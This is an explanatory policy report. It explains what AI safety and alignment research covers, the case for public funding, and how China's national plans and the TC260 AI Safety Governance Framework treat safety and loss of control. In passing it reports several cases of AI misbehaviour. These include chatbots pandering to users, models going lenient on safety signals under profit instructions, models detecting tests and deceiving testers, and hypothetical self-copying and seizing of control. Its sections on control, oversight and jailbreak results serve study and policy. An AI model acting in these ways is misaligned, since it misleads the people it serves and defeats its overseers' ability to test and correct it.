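# How national AI strategies incorporate technical AI safety and value alignment research

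## What safety and alignment research is, and how a national plan can support it

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and tasks for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) across a country. Canada's 2017 strategy is generally considered the first. China and Finland followed within the year, and by the end of 2025 governments had published 95 strategies. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 of these documents and found that 71 support AI research and 68 promote ethical AI use. Those counts don't show how many governments support AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems under human oversight and in line with human intentions. Value alignment is the best-known part of this field.

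Safety and alignment research exists because of how developers build modern AI. They train a model, a very large program with adjustable internal numbers, on huge amounts of text and other data, and keep adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A model can score well and still do something nobody wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes chatbots whose training rewarded answers that users approved of. These chatbots learned to pander to users' opinions, in some cases feeding a mental health crisis. The extreme form of this worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control. The contributors judge that current systems are not capable enough for this, but they also report growing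 evidence of the component skills.

### Six lines of research

Value alignment, or alignment for short, means making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society intend. For example, a researcher might test whether an assistant will still flag a safety problem after its owner tells it to look after the company's profits. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports 3,600 such trials with eight models. A vaguely worded profit instruction raised the share of lenient judgments on ambiguous safety signals by 6.8 percentage points. Some models did not change, and others shifted by more than 20 points. An equally forceful instruction to put safety first had no effect, so the result looks like a failure of alignment rather than ordinary obedience. The *Singapore Consensus* states that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's models have, so most alignment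 research works on behaviour alone.

Oversight is people's ability to check what an AI system does and to correct it, including on work they could not do themselves. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK's AI Security Institute announced in May 2026, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating after something goes wrong. If an AI system writes a hundred thousand lines of code overnight, a reviewer with one working day would struggle to find out whether the code is sound. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments instead of the work. Another is to check a model's reasoning step by step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds mostly theoretical evidence for debate, and evidence for step-by-step checking mainly from mathematics and coding, where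 a step often has a verifiable answer. It concludes that nobody can yet rank these methods for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in real use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a legal duty of human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

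Control covers the limits, monitoring and means of intervention that should work even if a system is not aligned. For example, a company that lets an AI agent change settings on its servers might require a person to approve certain changes. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, nearly all of the most advanced systems are monitored in some way, though the rigour varies widely. Researchers have sketched a "safety case", a structured argument that control measures suffice for deploying a powerful and possibly misaligned model, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that no one has demonstrated one. Some official bodies use the word "control" more broadly. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA, the US defence research agency, describes it as "ensuring reliable performance".

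Interpretability is research on how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. When a chatbot states something false, it is very hard to tell from the outside whether it lacked the fact or represented the fact internally and stated the opposite. Some developers now use interpretability tools to back up their alignment tests and to monitor models as they run. But the *Singapore Consensus* says it is unclear whether the newer techniques work better than simpler ones.

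Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under unusual conditions or deliberate attack. A typical question is whether a model that refuses to help with a crime will still refuse when a determined user keeps trying. Usually, it eventually complies. One competition in 2025 produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. The UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system its institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, but stressed that safeguards were improving. Attacks now take far more effort than they did.

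Safety evaluation means testing a model for unwanted behaviour or dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI and do or fund research on its safety, depend on these tests, which are becoming less reliable. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Apollo Research, a testing company, concluded that its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not count as reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be under test.

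### What this research is not

Government strategies often place this work under one heading with three neighbours, which makes it easy to overcount.

AI ethics is the field closest to safety and alignment research. Its rules deal with matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency in the systems people already use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats ethics and safety as separate literatures and lists terms that mark the safety literature, including loss of control, power-seeking and "reward hacking", where a system finds a shortcut to a high score. Bengio and colleagues made a similar distinction when they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact from the 2026 edition of their report. The two fields overlap on the question of whose values a system should follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises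 alignment researchers for obscuring that question with talk of universal human values. But a government can promise ethical AI without ever funding an alignment project, so the 68 strategies with ethical commitments are poor evidence of support for alignment.

Content moderation means deciding which outputs a service may show and blocking the rest. It can be hard to separate from alignment because the same training methods serve both purposes. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a censor could use alignment techniques to suppress speech, but it does not call for halting the research, because badly aligned systems also cause harm. A rule that forbids chatbots to discuss a subject is a content rule, whatever technique enforces it, while research on whether anyone can make a model follow its rules reliably is alignment research.

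Safety research is harder to separate from cybersecurity. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concerns specific to AI, such as alignment, control and interpretability, from high-stakes versions of familiar security problems, such as model theft. It classes deliberate attacks on models as security problems, though many safety researchers would count them under robustness. A budget line for "AI security" could therefore pay for alignment work, better data-centre security, or both. The ambiguity is greater in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security".

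### Why a government might pay, and why it might not

Private companies spend heavily on AI, so the case for public funding has to show that they will leave important work undone. The usual argument is that safety is a public good, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Everyone benefits from it, and one party's benefit doesn't reduce another's, but whoever does the work bears the costs. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that its results spill over to competitors. It suggests that exploratory work is probably in short supply for this reason and argues that public grants are essential.

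Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked the argument out as a formal model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, say travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers and the provider does not. Both can pay for extra safety training, and each agency's cost per unit of output is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

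where *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training and β sets how fast that penalty shrinks. The provider profits from safety only through the access fees it can negotiate, and these return only part of the value it creates. So it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The agencies tend to err the other way and, under pressure from their rivals, invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In other words the shortfall sits with the company that trains the model. The model covers ordinary errors only, not catastrophic ones. For catastrophes the gap is presumably wider, since most of the damage would fall on people who are party to no contract with the provider, but Tsoy does not show that.

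Governments have begun to make the same case. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announces a US research programme, says that many AI problems important to national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimated that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment, or 0.3% of the venture capital that went into AI start-ups in 2024. This is a rough figure. Fox took an outside estimate of $176 million for companies, charities and universities, added $100 million for AI safety institutes and left a generous margin. The estimate dates from March 2025, and spending may well have grown since. Even if it were wrong by a factor of five, a mid-sized government could make a visible difference.

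O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 research areas on how much solving the problem would reduce the risk of severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Of the 53 who answered, 52 rated at least one area highly on both. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Eight other areas, including work on how models reason internally, were rated important but too hard for that budget, and probably need larger programmes over several years. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited took part, and some of the top scores come from three or four people, so the ranking is a rough guide at best.

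The main objection to public support is that this research is the companies' job and that only they can do it. They hold the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and the computing power to experiment on them. They also have a commercial reason to act, because a model that does what its user wants is a better product. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found that company research already concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. Some methods are also inexpensive enough for a company to try without a grant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes adding synthetic data to the ordinary training mix, which improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability. Public money might therefore subsidise product development. The *Singapore Consensus* itself cautions against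 "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work that brings no net gain in safety, and notes that better oversight methods could help developers build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that, in theory, a user could get the benefits of a well-aligned model without anyone solving alignment, by consulting several imperfect models from rival companies. The result requires that some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to the user's own. Biases that pull in different directions can cancel out, but if every company trains its models in a similar way and they all share the same flaw, no mix will remove it.

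The objection about models and computing power is factually right but weaker than it seems. Governments can subsidise access to frontier models, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Secure arrangements that let outsiders test a model without copying it are technically possible, although companies have been slow to adopt them. FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* points out that much of the expertise is outside the big companies, in universities and start-ups. Not all safety research needs large amounts of computing power, either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that adding dedicated computing power helps relatively little where much safety progress happens without it. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) recommends directing federal money to the problems that large companies cannot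 or will not address, which is more sensible than trying to outspend the industry.

For products, commercial pressure works best on failures that customers notice. A chatbot that insults people loses business quickly, but a model that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere may lose none for a long time. *Who Will Make Money on AI* argues that customers may demand more safety or less depending on how AI companies earn their money. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the think tank IAPS, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 61 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between 2022 and mid-2024, and identified lines of research that the three companies had little incentive to pursue. The details will have changed since then. The case for public funding is therefore good for exploratory research and independent testing,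 and weak for techniques that companies would soon adopt anyway to please their customers.

Two other papers question whether alignment is the right goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values are too underspecified to serve as a target and that well-behaved models would not guarantee a safe society. It favors spending on harm reduction and more resilient institutions instead. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that extra funding for current alignment techniques involves a trade-off, because a system that faithfully serves its operator also serves a malicious one. These are reasons not to spend the whole budget on alignment, but they don't justify spending nothing on safety research. Fox's answer to the first paper is that governments would badly need to know if a serious, well-funded attempt at alignment failed.

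### From a sentence to a result

Turning a line in a strategy into usable findings takes several steps, and a recent US example shows most of them. DARPA (2026) traces its AI Forge programme to one sentence of America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, which gave DARPA the lead on a programme for interpretability, control and robustness against attack. About ten months later, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the programme together with a request for information, which invites universities to describe what they could do but offers no funding. The replies feed into a formal call for proposals, followed by a pitch day, a review and the awards. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page of the programme's online forum, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

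*AI Forge* is young, so a different example helps to illustrate the last step. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for human oversight of AI systems, and its acknowledgements list grants by number from the German Research Foundation, the German research ministry and the Dutch Research Council. Anyone can use a grant number to trace a result to a public budget, but not to determine whether a national strategy influenced the award. Many research councils would have funded the same people without a strategy.

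A commitment can stall at any point on this route. If the strategy names no agency, no official has to act. An agency may receive the task without a budget, or collect information and never issue a call for proposals. Grants may drift towards ordinary security or reliability work, where results come faster. Grant holders may not get access to the models they need to study. Even good results may go unused, which is a serious gap. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had applied them.

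### Five questions for any national plan

Faveri and Bhasin see a structural gap between the promises in national strategies and the choices that would fulfill them. Five questions help locate that gap in a given country.

1. What does the text name? "Trustworthy AI" can mean almost anything. "Research on interpretability" is something that a ministry can fund and an outsider can look for.
2. What legal or political force does it have? A statute can oblige an agency to act. A plan signed by a head of government binds officials for as long as that government cares about it, and an expert report binds nobody.
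3. Who carries it out? It matters whether the body in charge has technical staff and access to frontier models, or only the power to convene meetings.
4. What money follows? The useful figure is the sum set aside for safety research, over a stated period. Governments more often announce a total for AI as a whole, and some of that may be old money under a new label.
5. What has the country delivered? Grants, papers, testing tools and evaluations of actual models all count, and those that developers have put to use count for most. For a programme that is only months old, an empty list is weak evidence of failure.

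## China's national plans from 2017 to the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's leaders have included AI safety in national plans since 2017, and since 2024 they have done so more often and in more important documents. They mostly promise regulation, risk monitoring and emergency response. Their closest commitment to alignment research is one line on interpretable algorithms and AI safety technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. That line doesn't mention alignment and has no specific funding attached.

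### How Chinese policy documents rank

Policy phrases in China usually start near the top of the political system and spread down, so it matters a lot where a sentence about safety appears.

| Document | Who issues it | What it can set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision or recommendations | The Communist Party's Central Committee, at a meeting called a plenum | The direction that all later documents follow |
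| Five-year plan | The government drafts it and the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, approves it | Ministry and provincial plans, budget priorities, formal reviews |
| State Council plan or opinion | The State Council, China's cabinet | Detailed tasks on one subject, such as AI |
| Annual work report | The premier; the planning agency issues its own | Priorities for the coming year |

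Laws and leaders' speeches fall outside this hierarchy. A law can bind both companies and officials if its drafters word it as a duty. A leader's speech is not formally binding, but officials and companies study it for cues.

As usual, the process for the 15th Plan began with the Central Committee, which adopted its Recommendations for the plan in October 2025. Xi Jinping, the Party leader and president, called them the guiding document (纲领性文件) for the period, in a speech reprinted in the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026), a study reader for officials. The government then drafted the full plan, and the NPC approved it on 12 March 2026. The NPC passed a law on five-year planning the same day, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The official explanation of the draft law, Li's *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明* (2026), presented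 it as the basic law for making such plans and seeing that officials carry them out. The law, as printed in Hubei Daily (2026), puts planning work under Party leadership and has chapters on drafting, approval, implementation and supervision. It deals with procedure, so the force of any line in a plan still depends on its wording.

The last chapter of the National People's Congress (NPC) *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) describes how the plan's goals are to be funded and carried out. Ministries and provinces must draw up work arrangements that they can carry out and assess, and annual plans must include the main targets. Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks, policies and projects, and the NPC's standing committee receives a mid-term evaluation. Officials must divide up responsibility for binding targets, but for industrial development and other "expected" results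 they only have to create good conditions. The plan sets no numerical target for AI safety research and makes no agency responsible for it, so this research is much easier to neglect than tasks that have both.

The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) shows what national AI policy can look like at the city level. By 2030, Chongqing aims to have core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and a usage rate above 90% for new AI devices and agents. For safety, it aims for a governance system and a regulatory framework that are "basically sound" (基本健全). An auditor could check the two numerical targets, but the safety goal is so vague that it is hard to see how the city could fail to meet it.

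### *Anquan* and "controllable"

One word that makes these documents hard to use as evidence is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". The 15th Plan promises 安全监测 for AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, translates this as "safety monitoring". EUCLERA's English translation of the whole plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has "security monitoring", although it translates the same word as "safety" in "safety regulatory framework" a few lines earlier. Either translation is acceptable, and even filtering forbidden content would fit the Chinese wording.

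The second word is "controllable" (可控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference, lists three things it can refer to: political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The 15th Plan clearly uses the third sense when it calls for a "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) ecosystem of hardware and software, meaning one that foreign governments cannot cut off. This sense is unrelated to whether an AI system obeys its operators.

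Officials sometimes mean roughly what safety researchers mean by control. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people", as AI Safety in China reported. This goal is still broader than control in the technical sense, and a government could pursue it through licensing rules without funding any research.

### From 2017 to 2025

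The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) in July 2017. By 2020, China was to match the leading countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it was to lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry above 400 billion yuan, and by 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan. In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said the core industries of China's "smart economy" exceeded 1 trillion yuan. If the two categories cover the same industries, which is not certain, China reached the 2030 figure about four years early.

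The 2017 plan also set a goal for China to be able to assess AI safety and keep AI under control by 2025 (安全评估和管控能力). Unlike the trillion-yuan target, this goal had no figure that could be checked. The plan called for research on AI behaviour and ethics, including a "multi-level" structure for ethical judgment, and on highly interpretable (高可解释性) machine learning. But it listed interpretability alongside the ability to generalise, as a feature of better AI rather than as a way for people to check systems they don't trust. Its slogan, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), is still in use nine years later.

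The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, had one brief line on the subject, which AI Safety in China translates as "accelerating AI safety technology innovation" (加快人工智能安全技术创新). The line appears in a passage on cybersecurity, between a clause on key cybersecurity technology and another on making the cybersecurity industry more competitive, so "AI security technology" is the more natural translation. The plan also had a separate box of frontier research topics, whose AI entry covered basic theory, chips, open-source platforms and fields such as speech and image recognition, but not safety.

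In July 2024, AI safety moved up to the highest rank of document when the Third Plenum of the Central Committee adopted a decision on reform that called for establishing a system of AI safety supervision (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause appears in the part on national security, right after biosecurity and cybersecurity. It gave regulators a mandate from the Party's top body but gave researchers nothing directly, since a supervision system can run on filings and inspections alone.

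In April 2025, at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen people, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). Later documents repeat this wording. In September, TC260, a standards body, turned the idea into guidelines for AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies to form response teams, hold drills and report serious cases to regulators. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, which regulators already knew how to handle, but do not mention loss of control.

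The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. It aims for a usage rate above 70% for new AI devices and agents by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, the source of Chongqing's figure. The safety paragraph is short but more technical than anything before it. It lists risks from "black box" models whose workings nobody can follow, hallucination (a model presenting false statements as fact) and algorithmic discrimination. Interpretability research tries to solve the first of these problems. The policy calls for forward-looking assessment and repeats Xi's monitoring formula, but it doesn't set up a research programme on any of the three.

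On 28 October 2025, the legislature revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, on AI. In it, the state promises to support AI research and development, provide data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and *anquan* oversight. Although a law outranks a policy opinion, this is not the strongest of the texts, because the article belongs to a chapter on what the state supports and promotes. As AI Safety in China points out, it creates no binding obligations for developers. It supports AI research in general and mentions safety only under oversight.

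### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The new plan has three passages that bear on safety research, and they differ in how much they commit the state to.

The most important passage is in Box 8, a list of frontier research tasks that also covers quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain science and space exploration. Under the AI entry, the state will develop AI chips and basic software, explore new model architectures, deepen research on key algorithms such as "interpretable" and "decision-capable" ones (可解释、可决策), and strengthen the research and use of AI data governance and *anquan* technology (数据治理和安全技术研究应用).

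The 2021 plan covered AI safety in its cybersecurity passage. The new plan lists it among the national research priorities instead, and its cybersecurity section doesn't mention AI by name. Because the box includes interpretability, a research council that wanted to fund alignment work could cite it in good faith.

It could also cite the box for very different work. The drafters paired interpretable algorithms with decision-capable ones, so they may have been thinking mainly of AI that hospitals and power companies can trust enough to buy. Even in Chinese, the last phrase can mean either data governance plus AI safety technology, or the governance and security of data. The second reading barely concerns model behaviour. The chapters on technology, digital development and national security don't use the Chinese words for alignment (对齐) or loss of control (失控).

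The phrase that attracted the most attention abroad is in Chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data, which calls for "exploring" paths to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The term is usually translated as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which commonly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. AI Safety in China describes this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023, and cautions that the Chinese term may not carry the same connotations as the English. Johanna Costigan goes further in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), an earlier collection of comments on the plan. She translates the term as "general-purpose" AI, which describes what a tool is for rather than how closely it resembles a human mind. "Exploring" is also a cautious verb. EUCLERA translates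 it as "actively exploring", but the Chinese has no word for "actively".

The plan doesn't link this phrase to any safety work. The same paragraph ends with a promise to build a system for evaluating what models can do (模型能力评估体系). That system could include tests for dangerous abilities, but it is more likely meant to measure progress, since the section is about making algorithms better and more efficient.

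Chapter 14, on governance, contains most of the safety language. The government will work towards a system of risk management over the full life cycle of AI (全生命周期风险管理制度), from development to use. It will also improve a framework for preventing risks through monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which repeats Xi's April 2025 formula almost word for word. It will strengthen the existing rules on algorithm registration, transparency and *anquan* assessments, and look into who should be liable when AI causes harm.

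The only harms this chapter names are data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information (数据滥用、深度伪造、泄露隐私), which the plan promises to crack down on under the law. All three are things people do with AI, not cases of a system pursuing something its makers didn't intend. Elsewhere the plan mentions AI's effect on jobs several times, so the planners were willing to name risks. But they left out black-box models and hallucination, which the AI+ policy had named seven months earlier. AI Safety in China defends the general wording as sensible in a document that has to last for five years. This argument has some merit, since a framework that doesn't name specific risks can cover new ones without a change to the plan.

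No passage in these chapters commits the state to alignment research. Chapter 14 commits it to risk management in some detail. Box 8 adds research on interpretable algorithms and on what might be safety technology, but sets no budget or deadline and names no responsible agency. Whether any of this leads to alignment work depends on the bodies that write the grant calls.

The plan also contains a third kind of sentence, which is easy to count by mistake because it concerns the use of AI for public safety rather than the safety of the AI itself. Chapter 13 calls for AI to "empower" *anquan* governance, and Box 10 calls for its use in policing, workplace safety and disaster relief.

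### Has safety risen, or does deployment still dominate?

Sources disagree on how many times the plan mentions AI. AI Safety in China examined "all 30 mentions". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's collection, counted 52, against six in the previous plan. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* gives more than 50 for the draft. The gap probably comes from different counting methods. Box 10, which lists the AI+ tasks, uses the Chinese term 17 times including headings, and counting passages instead of words would give a much lower total. Either figure shows that AI matters far more to the planners than it did in 2021, but these counts don't measure the plan's attention to safety.

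Evidence beyond the plan also supports the view that safety has become a higher priority. The premier's work report of March 2026 was the first to call for better AI governance. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised in its own report to speed up a framework for preventing AI safety risks. Its report a year earlier had only briefly mentioned integrating safety and ethics into research and applications. Companies have also done a little more on safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese developers signed in December 2024, closely modelled on those companies worldwide had made at a summit in Seoul. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, signed the first version but did not join the second round the following year.

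The argument for the other reading is that the plans give safety little weight compared with development and adoption. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, also in DigiChina's collection, describes AI in the new plan as the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, supported by large computing clusters, national data collections and state purchases of computing services. Chorzempa notes that the planners often use the word "accelerate". The work report that first mentioned AI governance also called for faster adoption of AI agents. Box 8 begins with chips and covers safety in the last of its four clauses, alongside data governance.

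Both readings are right, since the first concerns safety's rank in policy and the second how much weight it gets. Safety now appears in every kind of document in the table above, up from one in 2017. But most of the increase was in regulation of uses that are already common. For readers interested in research on keeping advanced systems aligned, the second reading is the better guide to where effort and money will go.

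Beijing's view of the technology may explain part of this. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. Costigan observes that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the premier's report for 2026, which suggests that officials think it is far off. A government that doesn't expect very powerful AI soon has less reason to fund research now on controlling it.

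### Xi's speech of July 2026

Four months after the plan, Xi made his first in-person appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where his speech went beyond the plan in three respects.

First, Xi told the audience that as AI advances, governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi applied the term to AI specifically, though in January he had used it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下), which leaves much less room for interpretation than "controllable".

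Second, he distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks come from the technology itself and secondary ones from its use. The three harms in the five-year plan are all secondary. Arcesati takes the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in model design.

Third, Xi spoke about the values of AI systems more directly than any of the plans had. The official English version is "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values" (用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能的价值观). The sentence comes from a section on respect between civilisations, next to a warning that AI must not erode cultural diversity. "Humanity's common values" is an established Party expression, which Xi has used since 2015 for peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. He was discussing whose values AI should reflect and didn't raise the part of value alignment that needs technical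 research, which is how to make a system reliably hold any values.

The specific promises in the speech were about spreading AI. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He announced no funding for safety research.

The specialists in DigiChina's July collection disagree about how much to read into this. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. She notes that leaders used to mention safety last, and that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Now that the models are close to the frontier, officials have more reason both to take their safety seriously and to appear to do so. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy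 Trivium China expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati is more doubtful, finding it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to her a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power.

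She proposes watching whether the speech leads to faster technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. The first sign came from China's AI regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the agency had flagged the risk of loss of control, along with biological risks from AI.

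## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates the internet and data use. Its fullest account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), published every September since 2024 by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. The framework is voluntary guidance, but it covers alignment and loss of control in much more detail than the five-year plans do. The newest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats models that deceive their testers as an existing problem.

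### Who writes it, and what force it has

TC260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards, writes the framework with other organisations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) lists leading research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the work on that edition. For version 3.0, TC260 enlisted the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre inside the CAC, again with research institutes and companies, according to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework therefore probably reflects fairly well what China's technical advisers can agree on when the regulator is involved.

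In announcing version 2.0, the CAC called the framework a "technical document" of the committee, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. That ranks below a law, a regulation or a national standard, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. Companies still have a reason to read it, because regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. He said this in a state television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Chinese transcript, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), uses the blunter word 标尺, a ruler for measuring companies. The interviewer adds that version 3.0 sets out prohibited acts in the downloading and use of open-source models. Prohibitions are unusual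 in voluntary guidance, so the drafters may expect regulators to enforce them.

The framework gets most of its force from the standards that follow it, which developers cannot easily avoid. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, a company must file a model with the CAC and meet the agency's standards before it can legally launch the model in China. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a blueprint of the standards needed to put it into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by that October. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to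 the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster.

In March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety. A group that also covered fields such as quantum computing previously did most of this work. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, according to AI Safety in China, whose publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined WG9. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the state think tank CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security testing. At the first meeting Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

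TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, were closer to everyday regulation. They cover the grading of AI applications, the maturity of companies' safety capabilities, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails (filters and limits around a model) and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could well involve alignment or control, but the list does not explicitly mention alignment or interpretability.

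### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, after social prejudice and changing views on employment and fertility. The one-sentence entry warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The scenario is hypothetical, and including self-awareness makes it more speculative than necessary, since a system could cause the same harm without it.

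Version 2.0 gave the idea more weight. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the new wording, in which AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it seeks resources and power. TC260 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website said was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer quote some of the countermeasures. An appendix calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and another passage suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

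Version 1.0 already included a measure to keep data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. The later edition repeats it in almost the same words, although Sheehan and Singer quote it when presenting that edition's treatment of weapons of mass destruction as an advance. The later edition did expand the discussion of the risk, adding a warning that terrorists could get weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents.

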